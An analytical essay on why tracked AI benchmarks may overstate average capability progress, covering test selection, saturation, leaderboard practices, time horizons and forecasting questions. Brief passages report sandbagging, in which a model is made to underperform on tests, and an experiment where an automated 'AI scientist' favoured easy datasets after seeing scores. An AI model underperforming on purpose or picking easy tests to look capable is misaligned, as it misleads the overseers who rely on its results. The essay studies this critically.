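- **Continuous reward:** it is easy to rank solutions to the same problem from better to worse.

The mechanism is reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for answers that a program scores highly, and the same program can score answers for a benchmark. Wei says that virtually all popular benchmarks of the past ten years have the first four properties, and that tests without them would struggle to become popular. Verifiable tasks are therefore more likely both to see progress and to be tracked, which biases the average progress on tracked tasks upward even if nobody picks tasks by their progress.

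Wei's evidence for the law is weaker than the mechanism. He notes that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that models have solved most of them so far. But these benchmarks include hardly any tasks that are difficult to verify, so they wouldn't show it if models had improved just as fast on those. "Proportional" is also imprecise, since nobody has put verifiability on a scale.

People can also make a task easier to verify. Wei notes that an answer key makes a competition problem trivial to check, and that good test cases do the same for a programming problem. Building a benchmark may therefore make the capability it measures easier to train. If so, tracking would cause some of the gap between tracked and untracked capabilities, and an untracked capability could begin to improve faster soon after someone started to measure it.

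Narayanan, who disagrees with much of what AI researchers say about reasoning, suspects something similar. A program can play millions of chess games and learn immediately who won each one, but no one can give immediate and accurate feedback on millions of legal arguments.

Erdil's and Wei's accounts both predict fast progress in mathematics and programming, so progress there can't show which is right. Cases where the accounts disagree are more useful. Recognizing objects in photographs is an ancient skill but easy to check, and AI improved at it dramatically from about 2012, which favours Wei. The visual questions that Kelly and colleagues use also have clear answers, but they account for most of the remaining errors, which favours Erdil.

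Senior management is the opposite case, a recent skill whose results are slow to judge. Erdil placed parts of it among the tasks AI would automate earlier, while warning that data is scarce, but Wei's law implies that AI should automate it late. A long record of how well AI manages organizations would help settle the question, but such a record is difficult to keep.

### Which questions are hard enough

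Benchmark builders delay saturation by choosing tasks that current models fail, but they avoid tasks so hard that scores would stay at zero for years. The tasks they choose are therefore just beyond current ability, where the next improvement in models is most likely to show.

Humanity's Last Exam is the best-known benchmark to filter out questions that models could already answer. Its questions also needed short, unambiguous answers that a program could grade and that nobody could quickly find on the internet. These requirements favour some subjects over others. Mathematics makes up 41% of the questions, and the humanities and social sciences combined make up 9%, according to *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026).

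When *Humanity's Last Exam* launched in January 2025, even the strongest models scored below 10%. In August 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led the testing firm Artificial Analysis' results page for the exam with 55.5%. Selecting questions that models had missed by chance could explain only a few points of this rise of more than 45 points, so most of it must be real progress on questions of this kind.

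Progress may even be greater than the scores suggest, because filtering also concentrates faulty questions. Baack and colleagues cite a July 2025 review by the research organization FutureHouse, which found that published research directly contradicted the official answers to about 29% of the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions. More than 60% of the exam's mentions in that year's model announcements came after the review, so the errors did little to discourage companies from using it.

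By autumn 2026 the exam was being phased out. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists it among "legacy" tests, and the firm's main index now uses HLE-Diamond. A new version may well be a better test, but its scores do not continue the old series. A forecaster who wants a trend longer than two years has to find a way to join the two series.

Benchmark builders look for questions that models fail, even when they want easy ones. *Humanity's First Exam* has 544 prompts, and its starting questions were chosen for being simple, relatable and surprising for a leading model to get wrong. The five best models still answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, which would normally make a new benchmark useless. *Humanity's First Exam* therefore also scores how consistently models succeed across repeated attempts and close variants of the same question. On that measure, the top five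 averaged only 85.8%. Whether a benchmark has any progress left to track can depend on its scoring rule as well as its questions.

### Which tests companies adopt and report

Too few people use most benchmarks for them to become a tracked series. *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch et al., 2021) found that researchers were concentrating on fewer and fewer datasets, and that datasets from 12 institutions accounted for more than half of the uses it counted. *Mapping Global Dynamics of Benchmark Creation and Saturation in Artificial Intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva et al., 2022) examined 3,765 benchmarks for image and language tasks. Many never came into wide use, and a large fraction of those that did soon approached saturation.

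Academic papers mattered most then, but today many people learn what a model can do from its developer's announcement, so Baack and colleagues studied those announcements. They collected all 231 benchmarks that 11 large developers mentioned when announcing 139 models in 2025. Of these benchmarks, 63% were each used by only one developer, and 39% appeared in the announcement of only one model. Even the most popular, a test based on the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), appeared in 47% of the announcements, and the fifteenth most popular appeared in 16%.

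The few tests that become widely used are similar. By the study's classification, ten of the 15 most popular test mathematics, alone or with other subjects, and three test programming. The measure of popularity combines the number of developers with the number of models, so one company can't push its favourite test to the top just by releasing many models. During the year, developers mentioned tests of mathematics, programming and general knowledge less often, and tests of planning and tool use more often. All 12 strategic planning benchmarks dated from 2025, so they were too new to show a long trend.

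Companies increasingly write the tests as well. Across all the benchmarks in the study, 44% of authors were affiliated with industry. For 2025 benchmarks that Western developers chose to highlight, the figure was 65%. The organizations whose progress people want to measure therefore have a large say in what gets measured, though this need not make the tests easy.

Different announcements can present the same test as a measure of different abilities. LiveCodeBench describes itself as a programming benchmark, but only 54% of the announcements that used it presented it that way. Others listed it under reasoning or agent-like skills. A reader counting how many abilities have improved could therefore count gains on this one benchmark several times.

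Baack and colleagues argue that the benchmarks companies highlight now serve mainly to tell a story of progress. Announcements are partly advertisements, so companies may show their best results and hide the rest, but the study cannot show how large the resulting bias is because its data contain only what companies published. A single author assigned the categories, though the others reviewed them. The study also leaves out model cards, the technical documents in which developers describe safety and security, so its picture may not hold for dangerous capabilities. Finding out whether scores rise faster on highlighted benchmarks than on others would require data over time.

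Competition also affects how much effort companies put into a score. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) mentions an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to get a high result on ARC-AGI, a well-known set of visual puzzles. A company would be unlikely to spend that much on a test few people had heard of, so the record would show fast progress on famous tests partly because of this spending.

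Eriksson and colleagues reviewed about 100 critiques of benchmarks from 2014 to 2024 and found commercial and competitive pressure to be a recurring theme. They found the critiques by following citations from well-known ones, so the review identifies problems but doesn't measure how common they are. One of these problems is sandbagging, in which developers program a model to underperform on a test. They might do this if a high score would bring unwelcome regulation.

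### Private tests on a public leaderboard

Some leaderboards let developers choose what to publish after they have seen the results. On Chatbot Arena, visitors ask a question, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings similar to Elo ratings in chess.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by researchers at the AI company Cohere and several universities, reported that a few large developers could privately test many versions of a model on the site Chatbot Arena and publish only the best. Meta tested 27 versions before it released its Llama 4 models. The researchers also estimated that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data from the site, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received about 30%. Developers can use this data to learn what the site's visitors like.

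Picking the best of many versions raises a rating even if all the versions are equally good. Suppose chance makes each measured rating vary with a standard deviation of 10 points. The best of 27 identical versions will then appear to be about 20 points better than it is. A competitor that submits only one version gets no such advantage.

The site's operators replied that the study contained errors and that any developer may submit versions for testing. They also objected to the assumption that the versions are equally good. If some versions are better, a developer who releases the one visitors prefer has improved the product, and its higher rating is deserved. This is a fair point, and votes cast after the developer has chosen a version can test it. If the version's rating falls in those votes, its earlier advantage was partly luck; otherwise the advantage was real. Cohere's own models compete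 on the site, so both sides have a stake in the dispute.

The practice matters most to a forecast if it changes over time. A constant bonus of 20 points would make every year's best model look better without changing the trend. If developers went from testing one version to testing 27 within a year, the bonus would look like a year of progress.

### Training targets and retirement

Developers can also train later models on questions similar to those in a popular benchmark. In worse cases, the benchmark's own questions end up in the training data, and a model can recall the answers. Scores can then overstate progress even in the capability the benchmark is supposed to measure.

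After enough of this, or enough real progress, the test saturates. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) studied how often that happens, using 60 text-based benchmarks. The candidates came from widely cited papers and from 61 technical reports and similar documents by large developers. Those documents used 190 benchmarks in total, and the study kept only those that appeared in at least five documents. It also added some tests to fill gaps and dropped those without good public scores.

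To measure saturation, they compared the best score s₁ with the fifth-best s₅ on a test of n questions:

SE = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n]

index = exp(−((s₁ − s₅) / SE)²)

SE is an estimate of how far chance alone could separate two scores. The index is near 1 if the top five models' scores are closer together than SE, and near 0 if they clearly differ. Akhtar and colleagues call a value of 0.7 or more high saturation. Twenty-nine of the 60 benchmarks reached it, and 14 of those were above 0.9.

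The exact count depends on how the study adjusts for the number of questions in a test, n. Ordinary statistics would divide by n, but the study divides by √n to keep test size from having too much influence. For example, if the best model scores 90% on a 400-question test and the fifth-best scores 85%, the test's index is 0.79, which counts as highly saturated. Dividing by n would give 0.01.

The index also doesn't depend on how high the scores are. Five models that all score 30% get an index of 1, although models could still improve a lot on the test. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation and acknowledge that they often cannot distinguish it from saturation with their data. So "nearly half" is a reasonable estimate of how many well-known tests no longer separated the best models in early 2026, but not of how many abilities AI had mastered.

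The study also tested some common beliefs about what makes a benchmark last:

| Suspected cause of saturation | What the study found |
|---|---|
| The questions are public | No clear difference between 52 public and 8 private tests |
| The test is only in English | More saturation, but these tests were also older, at 49 months on average against 33 |
| Crowdworkers wrote the questions, not experts | More saturation; expert-made tests held up better at similar ages |
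| The format is multiple choice | No clear difference |
| The test is old | 43% saturated among tests up to two years old, 55% among those over five years old |

Eight private tests are too few to show that secrecy is useless. The difference by age isn't statistically significant alone, but age was one of the two most consistent predictors of saturation when the researchers considered all the factors together. The other was size. Larger tests saturated less, partly because the formula gives a lower index for a larger n whenever the top models differ at all. The sample leaves out tests that developers tried once or twice and dropped, so it is weak evidence of how most benchmarks fall out of use.

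Akhtar and colleagues listed ARC-AGI among the expert-designed tests that had resisted saturation for years. Such resistance can end quickly. OpenAI's model announcement, *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), reports scores of 99.9% on the third version of ARC-AGI and 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems.

Benchmarks are now retired quickly enough to interrupt most records of scores over time. In the study of announcements, the four most popular benchmarks of 2025 were AIME 2025, GPQA Diamond (difficult science questions), LiveCodeBench and MMLU-Pro (questions from many academic subjects). By autumn 2026, Artificial Analysis had moved all four to its legacy list. Its main index contains newer tests, including the "hard subset" of a physics benchmark whose first version is already on the legacy list. Each replacement is again selected for difficulty, and long-running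 series of scores become rare. Of the benchmarks in the 2025 announcements, 72% were at most about three years old.

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real programming problems from open-source projects, and a model passes a problem if its change satisfies the project's tests. In 2025 it was the seventh most popular benchmark overall and fourth among models whose weights are not public. In February 2026, according to Epoch AI, OpenAI said that the benchmark had lost its value. Models had seen some of the problems in training, which raised their scores, while many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions, which lowered them. If scores levelled off near the top, it could mean that models had stopped improving or that the remaining problems were impossible to pass honestly.

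### When AI systems choose the tests

People have made most of these choices so far, but AI systems will make some of them as they take over more research. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) tested whether two open-source "AI scientists" favour easy benchmarks. These programs use language models to plan experiments, run them and write the paper.

The team invented a task so that neither system could have learned it from the internet. Each example is a row of coloured shapes, labelled "accept" or "reject" according to a hidden rule. They built 20 datasets in five levels of difficulty, gave them random five-letter names and shuffled their order in every run. They told each system to choose four, either without seeing any scores or after seeing the best previous score on each dataset, which was higher for the easier ones.

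The AI Scientist v2 clearly named its datasets in 308 of 1,000 runs without scores and 350 of 1,000 with them. Without scores, its choices were spread about evenly over the five difficulty levels. With scores, the share of choices from the easiest level rose from 18.0% to 47.1%, and the share from the second-hardest fell from 18.2% to 9.0%.

Agent Laboratory instead took the first four datasets on the list, whatever they were, in 82% of the runs in which it made a choice. Removing the scores made little difference. Choosing by position doesn't favour easy tests when the order is random, but in practice well-known benchmarks often come first, so a system like this would make them still more dominant.

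The experiment does not show that The AI Scientist v2 was trying to look good. It had only meaningless names and earlier scores to choose from, and may have taken a high score as a sign of a reliable dataset. Both programs also relied on models now well over a year old. A preference for easy tests would mainly make AI look more capable than it is and saturate benchmarks sooner. It would not necessarily make progress look faster, because a test on which earlier methods already score highly has little room left for improvement.

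Readers of the finished papers would have little chance of noticing a bad benchmark choice. Luo and colleagues used a language model to look for bad benchmark choices and three other kinds of flaw in the systems' research. The model was right 51% of the time when given only the paper, about the same as random guessing, and 74% when also given the logs and code.

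## Do the tracked AI domains improve faster than the others?

By definition, nobody has recorded progress in untracked domains, so researchers can only compare closely tracked domains with less tracked ones. If attention and progress are correlated, this comparison probably understates the difference between tracked and untracked domains, because even the less tracked domains attracted enough attention for someone to write a test and run several generations of models on it.

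People can also easily mistake a difference in level for a difference in speed. AI may be far better at programming than at clicking the right button on a screen and still be improving equally fast at both. Selection would then mislead people about what AI can do today but not about how quickly it improves. Much of the evidence that people cite for uneven progress is only about levels.

### Time horizons in different domains

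Comparing speeds takes a unit that means roughly the same in every domain. The main candidate is the time horizon, which grades tasks by how long they take people. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models, introduced the measure in March 2025. It paid skilled people to do a set of tasks and recorded how long they took. It then gave the same tasks to AI models and fitted a curve to each model's successes and failures, of roughly this form:

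chance of success = σ(β × (log₂ h − log₂ t))

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and σ is the S-shaped curve that Ho and colleagues also use. When a task is as long as the horizon, the difference is zero and the chance of success is 50%. The slope β sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. On METR's tasks, β averages about 0.6, so each doubling of a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. A model with a one-hour horizon would then complete about 65% of half-hour tasks, 35% of two-hour tasks and 23% of four-hour tasks.

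METR's original tasks all came from software engineering and research. On those tasks, the time horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps every four months from 2024. In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* extended the comparison to other kinds of task. METR ran almost no new experiments for it. Instead, METR chose nine existing benchmarks that had public scores for many leading models and tasks whose human completion times it could estimate. It treated self-driving separately.

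| Domain | Time horizon of the best models | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Science questions, mathematics contests, programming | 50 to 200 minutes | 2 to 6 months |
| Using a computer through its screen or a web browser | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Self-driving (Tesla) | Measured differently | About 20 months |
| Answering questions about videos | No meaningful value | None |

Computer use was about two years behind programming and mathematics but was not falling further behind. A forecaster who judged AI by its programming ability would have badly overestimated how well it could operate a computer in 2025, but would have been roughly right about how fast it was improving. METR found no domain in which progress was clearly slower than exponential.

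Self-driving improves more slowly than the other domains in the table. A doubling every 20 months means a gain of about 1.5-fold a year, while a doubling every four months means eightfold. Self-driving is also the only entry that does not come from a benchmark, since METR used data on how the cars perform between failures. That fits the suspicion that AI improves faster on tests than in use, but the data cover one product from one company, in a domain where mistakes can kill people. People also follow progress in self-driving, so it is not an example of an untracked domain.

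The video tests show that a common unit may not exist for every domain. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 82% of questions about videos under two minutes long and 67% of questions about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extrapolating that gradual decline would give the model a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, but this is a poor measure of its ability because questions about longer videos are not necessarily harder. METR therefore left video out of its main comparison.

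METR calls its result for any single benchmark fairly noisy. For OSWorld, a set of everyday computer tasks, it based human times on the length of demonstrations and adjusted them for people's 72% success rate. For a mathematics contest, it estimated how a test-taker should divide three hours among 15 questions. Many leaderboards publish only a total score, which isn't enough to estimate both the horizon and the slope, so METR assumed a slope of 0.6. When it tried this shortcut on LiveCodeBench, a programming test with more detailed data, the horizon appeared to grow faster than it did under the better method.

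METR also considers it plausible that people build benchmarks in domains where they expect progress soon, which would leave slower domains out of the comparison. It points out that management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, depend mostly on skills that these benchmarks do not test. METR had only one benchmark for judging whether domains with short horizons catch up or stagnate.

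Progress may be unequal even where doubling times are equal. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 228 software tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Among tasks that take humans between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly more difficult for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

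METR's figures put the time horizon for computer use in 2025 somewhere between half a minute and five minutes, at the edge of the range where doublings take little progress in software. If computer tasks behave like software tasks, which nobody has checked, computer use could have been doubling as fast as programming while making less real progress.

The software trend has held up better. ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated it in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowing for failed human attempts and uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, while a plausible systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. However, METR may have had stronger people attempt the harder tasks, which could change the doubling time too.

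METR's regularly updated page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes AI capabilities as uneven, or "jagged", compared with those of people. METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. Its own tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria that a program can check. METR has found that AI agents do worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole.

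In May 2026 METR, which publishes the best-known series, added a notice that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had. Some of that year's leading models had no published time horizon. So a forecaster who wanted to compare computer use with programming in 2026 had no reliable current rate of improvement for either.

### Well-specified tasks and judgement

In November 2026 METR published evidence that progress on the most measurable tasks had sped up. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), summarized in Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), examines how much AI is accelerating the company's own research. A small team spent 11 weeks on the assessment, reviewing internal data on released and unreleased models and interviewing about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving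 its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice the earlier pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

The estimate ranges from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4-fold when models from other companies are included. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives METR's overall range as about 1.3 to 3 and the comparison period as March 2024 to October 2025. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), most of the METR staff who worked on the assessment judged the figure to be two. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check how METR weighed it.

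METR's finding covers only well-specified tasks, and this restriction matters more for selection than the exact multiple. Suppose AI used to gain 10 points a year on well-specified tasks and 5 on tasks that need judgement. If a common factor doubled both rates, they are now 20 and 10, and AI still improves twice as fast on well-specified tasks. If only the rate on well-specified tasks doubled, the rates are now 20 and 5, and AI improves four times as fast on those tasks. METR's finding is compatible with both cases.

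Two weeks later, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements of public models. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an account in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR added much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. In one of these, models designed new AI tests for METR's researchers, who found none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

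AI was weak at these kinds of task, which have been missing from the record. But a single measurement can't show how fast AI is improving at them. The models of 2024 might have produced far worse test designs, and even then a count of useful designs would miss the improvement, because it would be zero for both years. If METR sets the same tasks again in 2027 and grades the designs on a finer scale, it will have the start of a tracked series on judgement.

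### Benchmarks that developers report and those they don't

Developers choose which scores to publish, partly to make their models look good, so models may do better on the benchmarks that appear in announcements. Ho and colleagues, at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, tested this with their statistical model, which puts many benchmarks on one scale.

They counted a benchmark as "optimized-for" if any of eight large developers had ever published a score on it. Because unreported benchmarks tend to be newer and harder, they kept only benchmarks from 2024 or later. This left nine reported benchmarks and ten unreported ones. They estimated every AI system's capability twice, once from each group, with one benchmark included in both groups to line up the two scales. They repeated this with each benchmark as the shared one.

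Capabilities were on average 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks. Ho and colleagues' central estimate is that the leading models gain about 0.55 units a year, so the gap equals 0.12 / 0.55 = 0.22 of a year of progress, or about two and a half months. This is closer to a fifth of a year than to the sixth they report. A sixth would match the faster pace of about 0.69 units a year that they estimate since spring 2024.

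To test whether chance could explain the gap, they split the benchmarks into random groups 100 times for each shared benchmark. The p-value, which is the share of random splits with a gap at least as large as the real one, ranged from 0.10 to 0.37 and averaged 0.22, so the gap isn't statistically significant. With only 19 benchmarks, though, the test could easily miss a modest effect.

The test is also worse at detecting training for a benchmark when all developers do it equally than when some do it more than others. It estimates each benchmark's difficulty from the scores, so if every developer trained equally hard for a benchmark and every model gained the same amount on the capability scale, the scores would look exactly as they would if the benchmark were easier. Only the shared benchmark, whose difficulty is held fixed, limits this problem.

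The 0.12-unit gap is a difference in level rather than in rate of improvement. If the whole gap opened within a single year, the reported benchmarks would have improved by 0.55 units that year and the unreported ones by 0.43, so the reported ones would have improved about 1.3 times as fast. If it opened over two years, they would have improved about 1.1 times as fast. If developers had reported benchmarks on which their models were already good, the rates might not differ at all.

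In a separate check, Ho and colleagues recalculated the rate of progress 100 times, each time dropping a random part of their full benchmark collection. The median was 0.54 units a year, and 95% of the results lay between 0.43 and 0.64. The choice among existing benchmarks can therefore change the measured rate by about a fifth in either direction.

Neither check covers the untracked domains. The unreported group includes tests of computer-aided design, creative writing and the factory-building game Factorio, so it is more varied than the tests in most announcements. But someone chose to build each of those tests, and Epoch AI then chose which scores to collect, with a preference for widely used benchmarks. Random subsets of such a collection agree with one another because they come from the same pool, just as random subsets of a volunteer web panel would agree even if the panel misrepresented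 the country.

### Tasks taken from real work

A better comparison would start from a list of what people do at work. Two benchmarks from autumn 2025 were attempts at this, and they produced very different results for the same generation of models.

OpenAI's GDPval, published in September 2025, selects occupations using economic statistics. It covers the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product and, within each, up to five occupations with the highest total wages among those done mainly on a computer. The resulting 44 occupations include lawyers, software developers and registered nurses. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, each requiring a finished product such as a report, a spreadsheet or a care plan. Other professionals compared a model's product with a human expert's without knowing which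 was which.

The rule for choosing occupations is explicit and repeatable, which is unusual for an AI benchmark. Within each occupation, however, experts chose the tasks rather than sampling them at random from a list of the work people do. Each task had to fit into a single set of instructions and end in a single product. A nurse's paperwork can therefore qualify, but most of a nurse's day, such as calming a frightened patient, has no chance of being included.

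In the first GDPval results, graders judged the work of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 to be as good as or better than the expert's in about 48% of comparisons. By March 2026, half a year later, OpenAI reported 83% for its GPT-5.4, a gain of 35 points on tasks where only a person can judge the quality of the work. Points on different tests are not comparable, but these results give no evidence that AI improved more slowly at professional work than at mathematics. OpenAI now also publicizes GDPval scores when it releases models, so the test no longer represents work that developers ignore.

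The Remote Labor Index, published in October 2025 by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, starts from the job categories on the freelancing site Upwork. Its designers removed categories that need physical work, conversation with a client or a long wait for results, which left 23. They collected finished projects from freelancers, including the original instructions and the work they delivered. The final set has 240 projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, and half of them took a person more than about 11 hours. An AI system succeeds on a project if its work would satisfy a reasonable client at least as well as the freelancer's.

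The best system, the agent Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Freelancers volunteered the projects, and the filters favour work that produces a file, so this is not a random sample of remote work either. But the usual selection effects should have made the projects easier for AI, and the score was still near zero.

Within about a month, the top AI score was 48% on one sample of real work and 2.5% on another. The scoring rules differ, the freelance projects are longer, and many of them need design software, video or sound. Benchmark designers have to make all of these choices, and depending on what they choose, a test of "real work" can find almost any level of performance. The first results of the Remote Labor Index don't show how fast AI is improving, and a score of 2.5% is so close to zero that failed projects could get much better without changing it much.

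A third source of real tasks is AI companies' own work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how coding agents speed up its research. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but only 25% of complex coding tasks on inference, the part of the software that runs a finished model. Programming is the domain that people track most closely, yet success rates varied this widely within one company's work. How well capabilities are measured varies within domains as well as between them.

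*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares OpenAI's data and similar figures from Google with the horizons that benchmarks would predict for the same models. At an 80% success rate, the predicted horizon is 33 times as long as the one OpenAI measured on its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam attributes this partly to selection, because benchmark designers need tasks that a machine can mark as pass or fail, and most work is messier.

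Part of the 33-fold gap may come from tasks that nobody could complete as specified, an objection that Naam also discusses. If 15% of a company's requests are impossible, an AI system must complete 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall, and its 80% horizon will look very short. The predicted horizons are also uncertain because Naam converts them from an index of benchmark scores.

Naam's claim about speed is more relevant here but rests on less data. OpenAI's internal horizon reportedly grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart would imply. If that continues, it will be the best evidence yet that benchmarks exaggerate progress within their own domain. But four months is a short time, and employees give harder tasks to better agents, which would hold the measured horizon down.

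Records that people keep for other reasons avoid some of these problems. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) counts serious software flaws disclosed by 21 notable organizations. These organizations disclosed about 1,500 in June 2026, more than 3.5 times the highest monthly count before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find such flaws by itself. Organizations were disclosing flaws long before AI could find them, so AI's success was not the reason they started. The increase suggests that rapid progress on cybersecurity tests carried over to real software, though Anthropic's partners were also searching unusually hard.

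### Series that did not speed up

Another test for skew is whether the acceleration since 2024 appears in every domain. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examines four series: Epoch AI's own index, METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and WeirdML, a test in which models write programs for unusual machine-learning problems. The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier part of each series and checked how well each curve predicted the following months.

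Three of the series had accelerated. A pair of straight lines fitted these best overall, one for ordinary language models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Reasoning models began with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as ordinary ones. On WeirdML, a single straight line with no acceleration fitted best.

The three series that accelerated concentrate on programming and mathematics, and even the general index includes mathematics benchmarks, so they are not independent pieces of evidence. Epoch AI warns that developers have targeted these areas and that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

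WeirdML is an exception, even though it is also a programming test. Epoch AI suggests that its unusual conditions may be part of the reason. A model gets five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools, a setup that recent training has not focused on. Ho and colleagues also list WeirdML among the benchmarks that no large developer had reported. Both points are consistent with progress following developers' attention, down to the format of the task. But the study has only about a year of data from before the reasoning models, so it could have missed an acceleration, and one benchmark without an acceleration is weak evidence for a general rule.

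Some of the slow series track tasks that were chosen partly because AI seemed bad at them. In July 2026 Epoch AI launched EBR-bench, the repeated strategy game at which models have improved little or not at all with practice, to detect when that changes. A list of such tests would make AI progress look slower than it is, just as a list of mathematics contests might make it look faster. Two weeks before EBR-bench, Epoch AI and METR launched MirrorCode, in which models rebuild real programs from scratch, and the best model already scored 56%.

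Slow domains can also speed up. When OSWorld, a benchmark of computer use, appeared in April 2024, the best model completed about 12% of its tasks. The 2026 edition of Stanford University's AI Index, an annual survey of the field, put the best score at about 66%, not far from the 72% that people achieved. Tracking probably caused some of the improvement, since OSWorld gave developers a clear target. Agents still do badly on many tasks in OSWorld's longer successor.

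The AI Index also reports that the best model read analogue clocks correctly only about half the time, in a year when AI won gold medals in mathematics. These results compare levels of performance, and a single score does not show whether clock-reading is improving slowly or has only recently begun to improve.

### How large the skew could be

These comparisons allow a rough range for the bias. If tracked capabilities improve k times as fast as untracked ones, and a share s of all capabilities is tracked, the records overstate the average speed by a factor of

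1 / (s + (1 − s) / k)

The table is based on a guess that people track a tenth of capabilities. A smaller share would change the results little, because the factor can never exceed k.

| Comparison | How much faster the first group improved (k) | Overstatement of average speed |
|---|---|---|
| Programming and mathematics against computer use | About 1 | None |
| Reported against unreported benchmarks, if the gap opened in one year | 1.3 | 1.3-fold |
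| Reasoning models' new pace against the old pace, if untracked capabilities kept to the old one | 2 to 3 | 1.8-fold to 2.5-fold |
| Programming, doubling every four months, against Tesla's self-driving | 5 | 3.6-fold |

The rows deserve different weights. The last row depends on one company's cars and on data from before the second half of 2025, and it compares a measure of reliability with a measure of task length. The second row has the most careful statistics, but it compares two groups of benchmarks that resemble each other. The third row is closest to the worry about untracked capabilities because it concerns the possibility that reinforcement learning speeds up progress only on tasks that a program can check, but WeirdML is its only direct evidence for the slower group.

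On present evidence, tracked domains may overstate how fast the average capability improves by a factor of up to about 2.5, or not at all. At the upper end, k is 3, so an untracked capability would need six years to improve as much as a tracked one does in two. Individual untracked capabilities can still improve faster than tracked ones. Historical ciphers went from neglected to mostly solved within a few weeks, and none of these comparisons could have included them beforehand.

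## How forecasting questions are chosen and what past forecasts show

In 2025, someone could have asked forecasters how many of the ciphers on Tomokiyo's list AI would solve by the end of 2026. Such a question needs a date, a source that will report the outcome, and a rule for what counts as AI solving a cipher. The date is easy to set, but the source would have been one person's website, and the question's writer would have had to decide who checks a solution and how much a person may help.

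A benchmark already provides most of what a forecasting question needs. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes LEAP, a roughly monthly survey that the Forecasting Research Institute runs with 339 experts, 60 "superforecasters" (people with excellent records in earlier forecasting tournaments) and about 1,400 members of the public. In the first question, participants forecast the highest score of any AI model on FrontierMath by the start of 2026, 2028 and 2031. Epoch AI, which built the benchmark, reports the scores. If Epoch AI changes the problems, the institute will pay for a test on the original ones. If reports stop because models score above 90%, at least three outside experts help decide the answer.

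Questions without a benchmark take more work to write. The panel's second question is what share of American ride-hailing trips driverless cars will provide. Murphy and colleagues found no official figure, so they divided Waymo's roughly 36,000 paid rides a day by their own estimate of 13.6 million total daily rides and got 0.27%. If nobody sold or tested an ability, the question writer would have to build a test first. The extra work draws question writers towards benchmarks even if they have no view about which abilities improve fastest.

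### What the question lists contain

| Exercise | Questions | Resting on benchmarks | Subjects of the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP, first three surveys (2025) | 18 | 2 | Use of AI, jobs, investment, electricity, science; the panel's own judgements |
| AI Digest's survey for 2025 | 11 | 5 | OpenAI's risk ratings (4), company revenue, public concern |
| Six neighbouring entries on Metaculus' AI list (2026) | 6 | 1, plus an IQ test | Jobs, chips, a music chart, a forecasting contest |

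Benchmarks play a small part in the expert panel, whose 18 questions cover AI's effects more broadly than its capabilities. Half of the questions concern money, jobs or the use of AI, and six ask for broad judgements, such as how much AI will affect society. Only three ask for an outside measurement of what AI models can do, and all three involve mathematics: the FrontierMath question, one on the Millennium Prize Problems (seven famous problems chosen in 2000), and one comparing open and closed models on FrontierMath, SWE-bench Verified and ARC-AGI-2.

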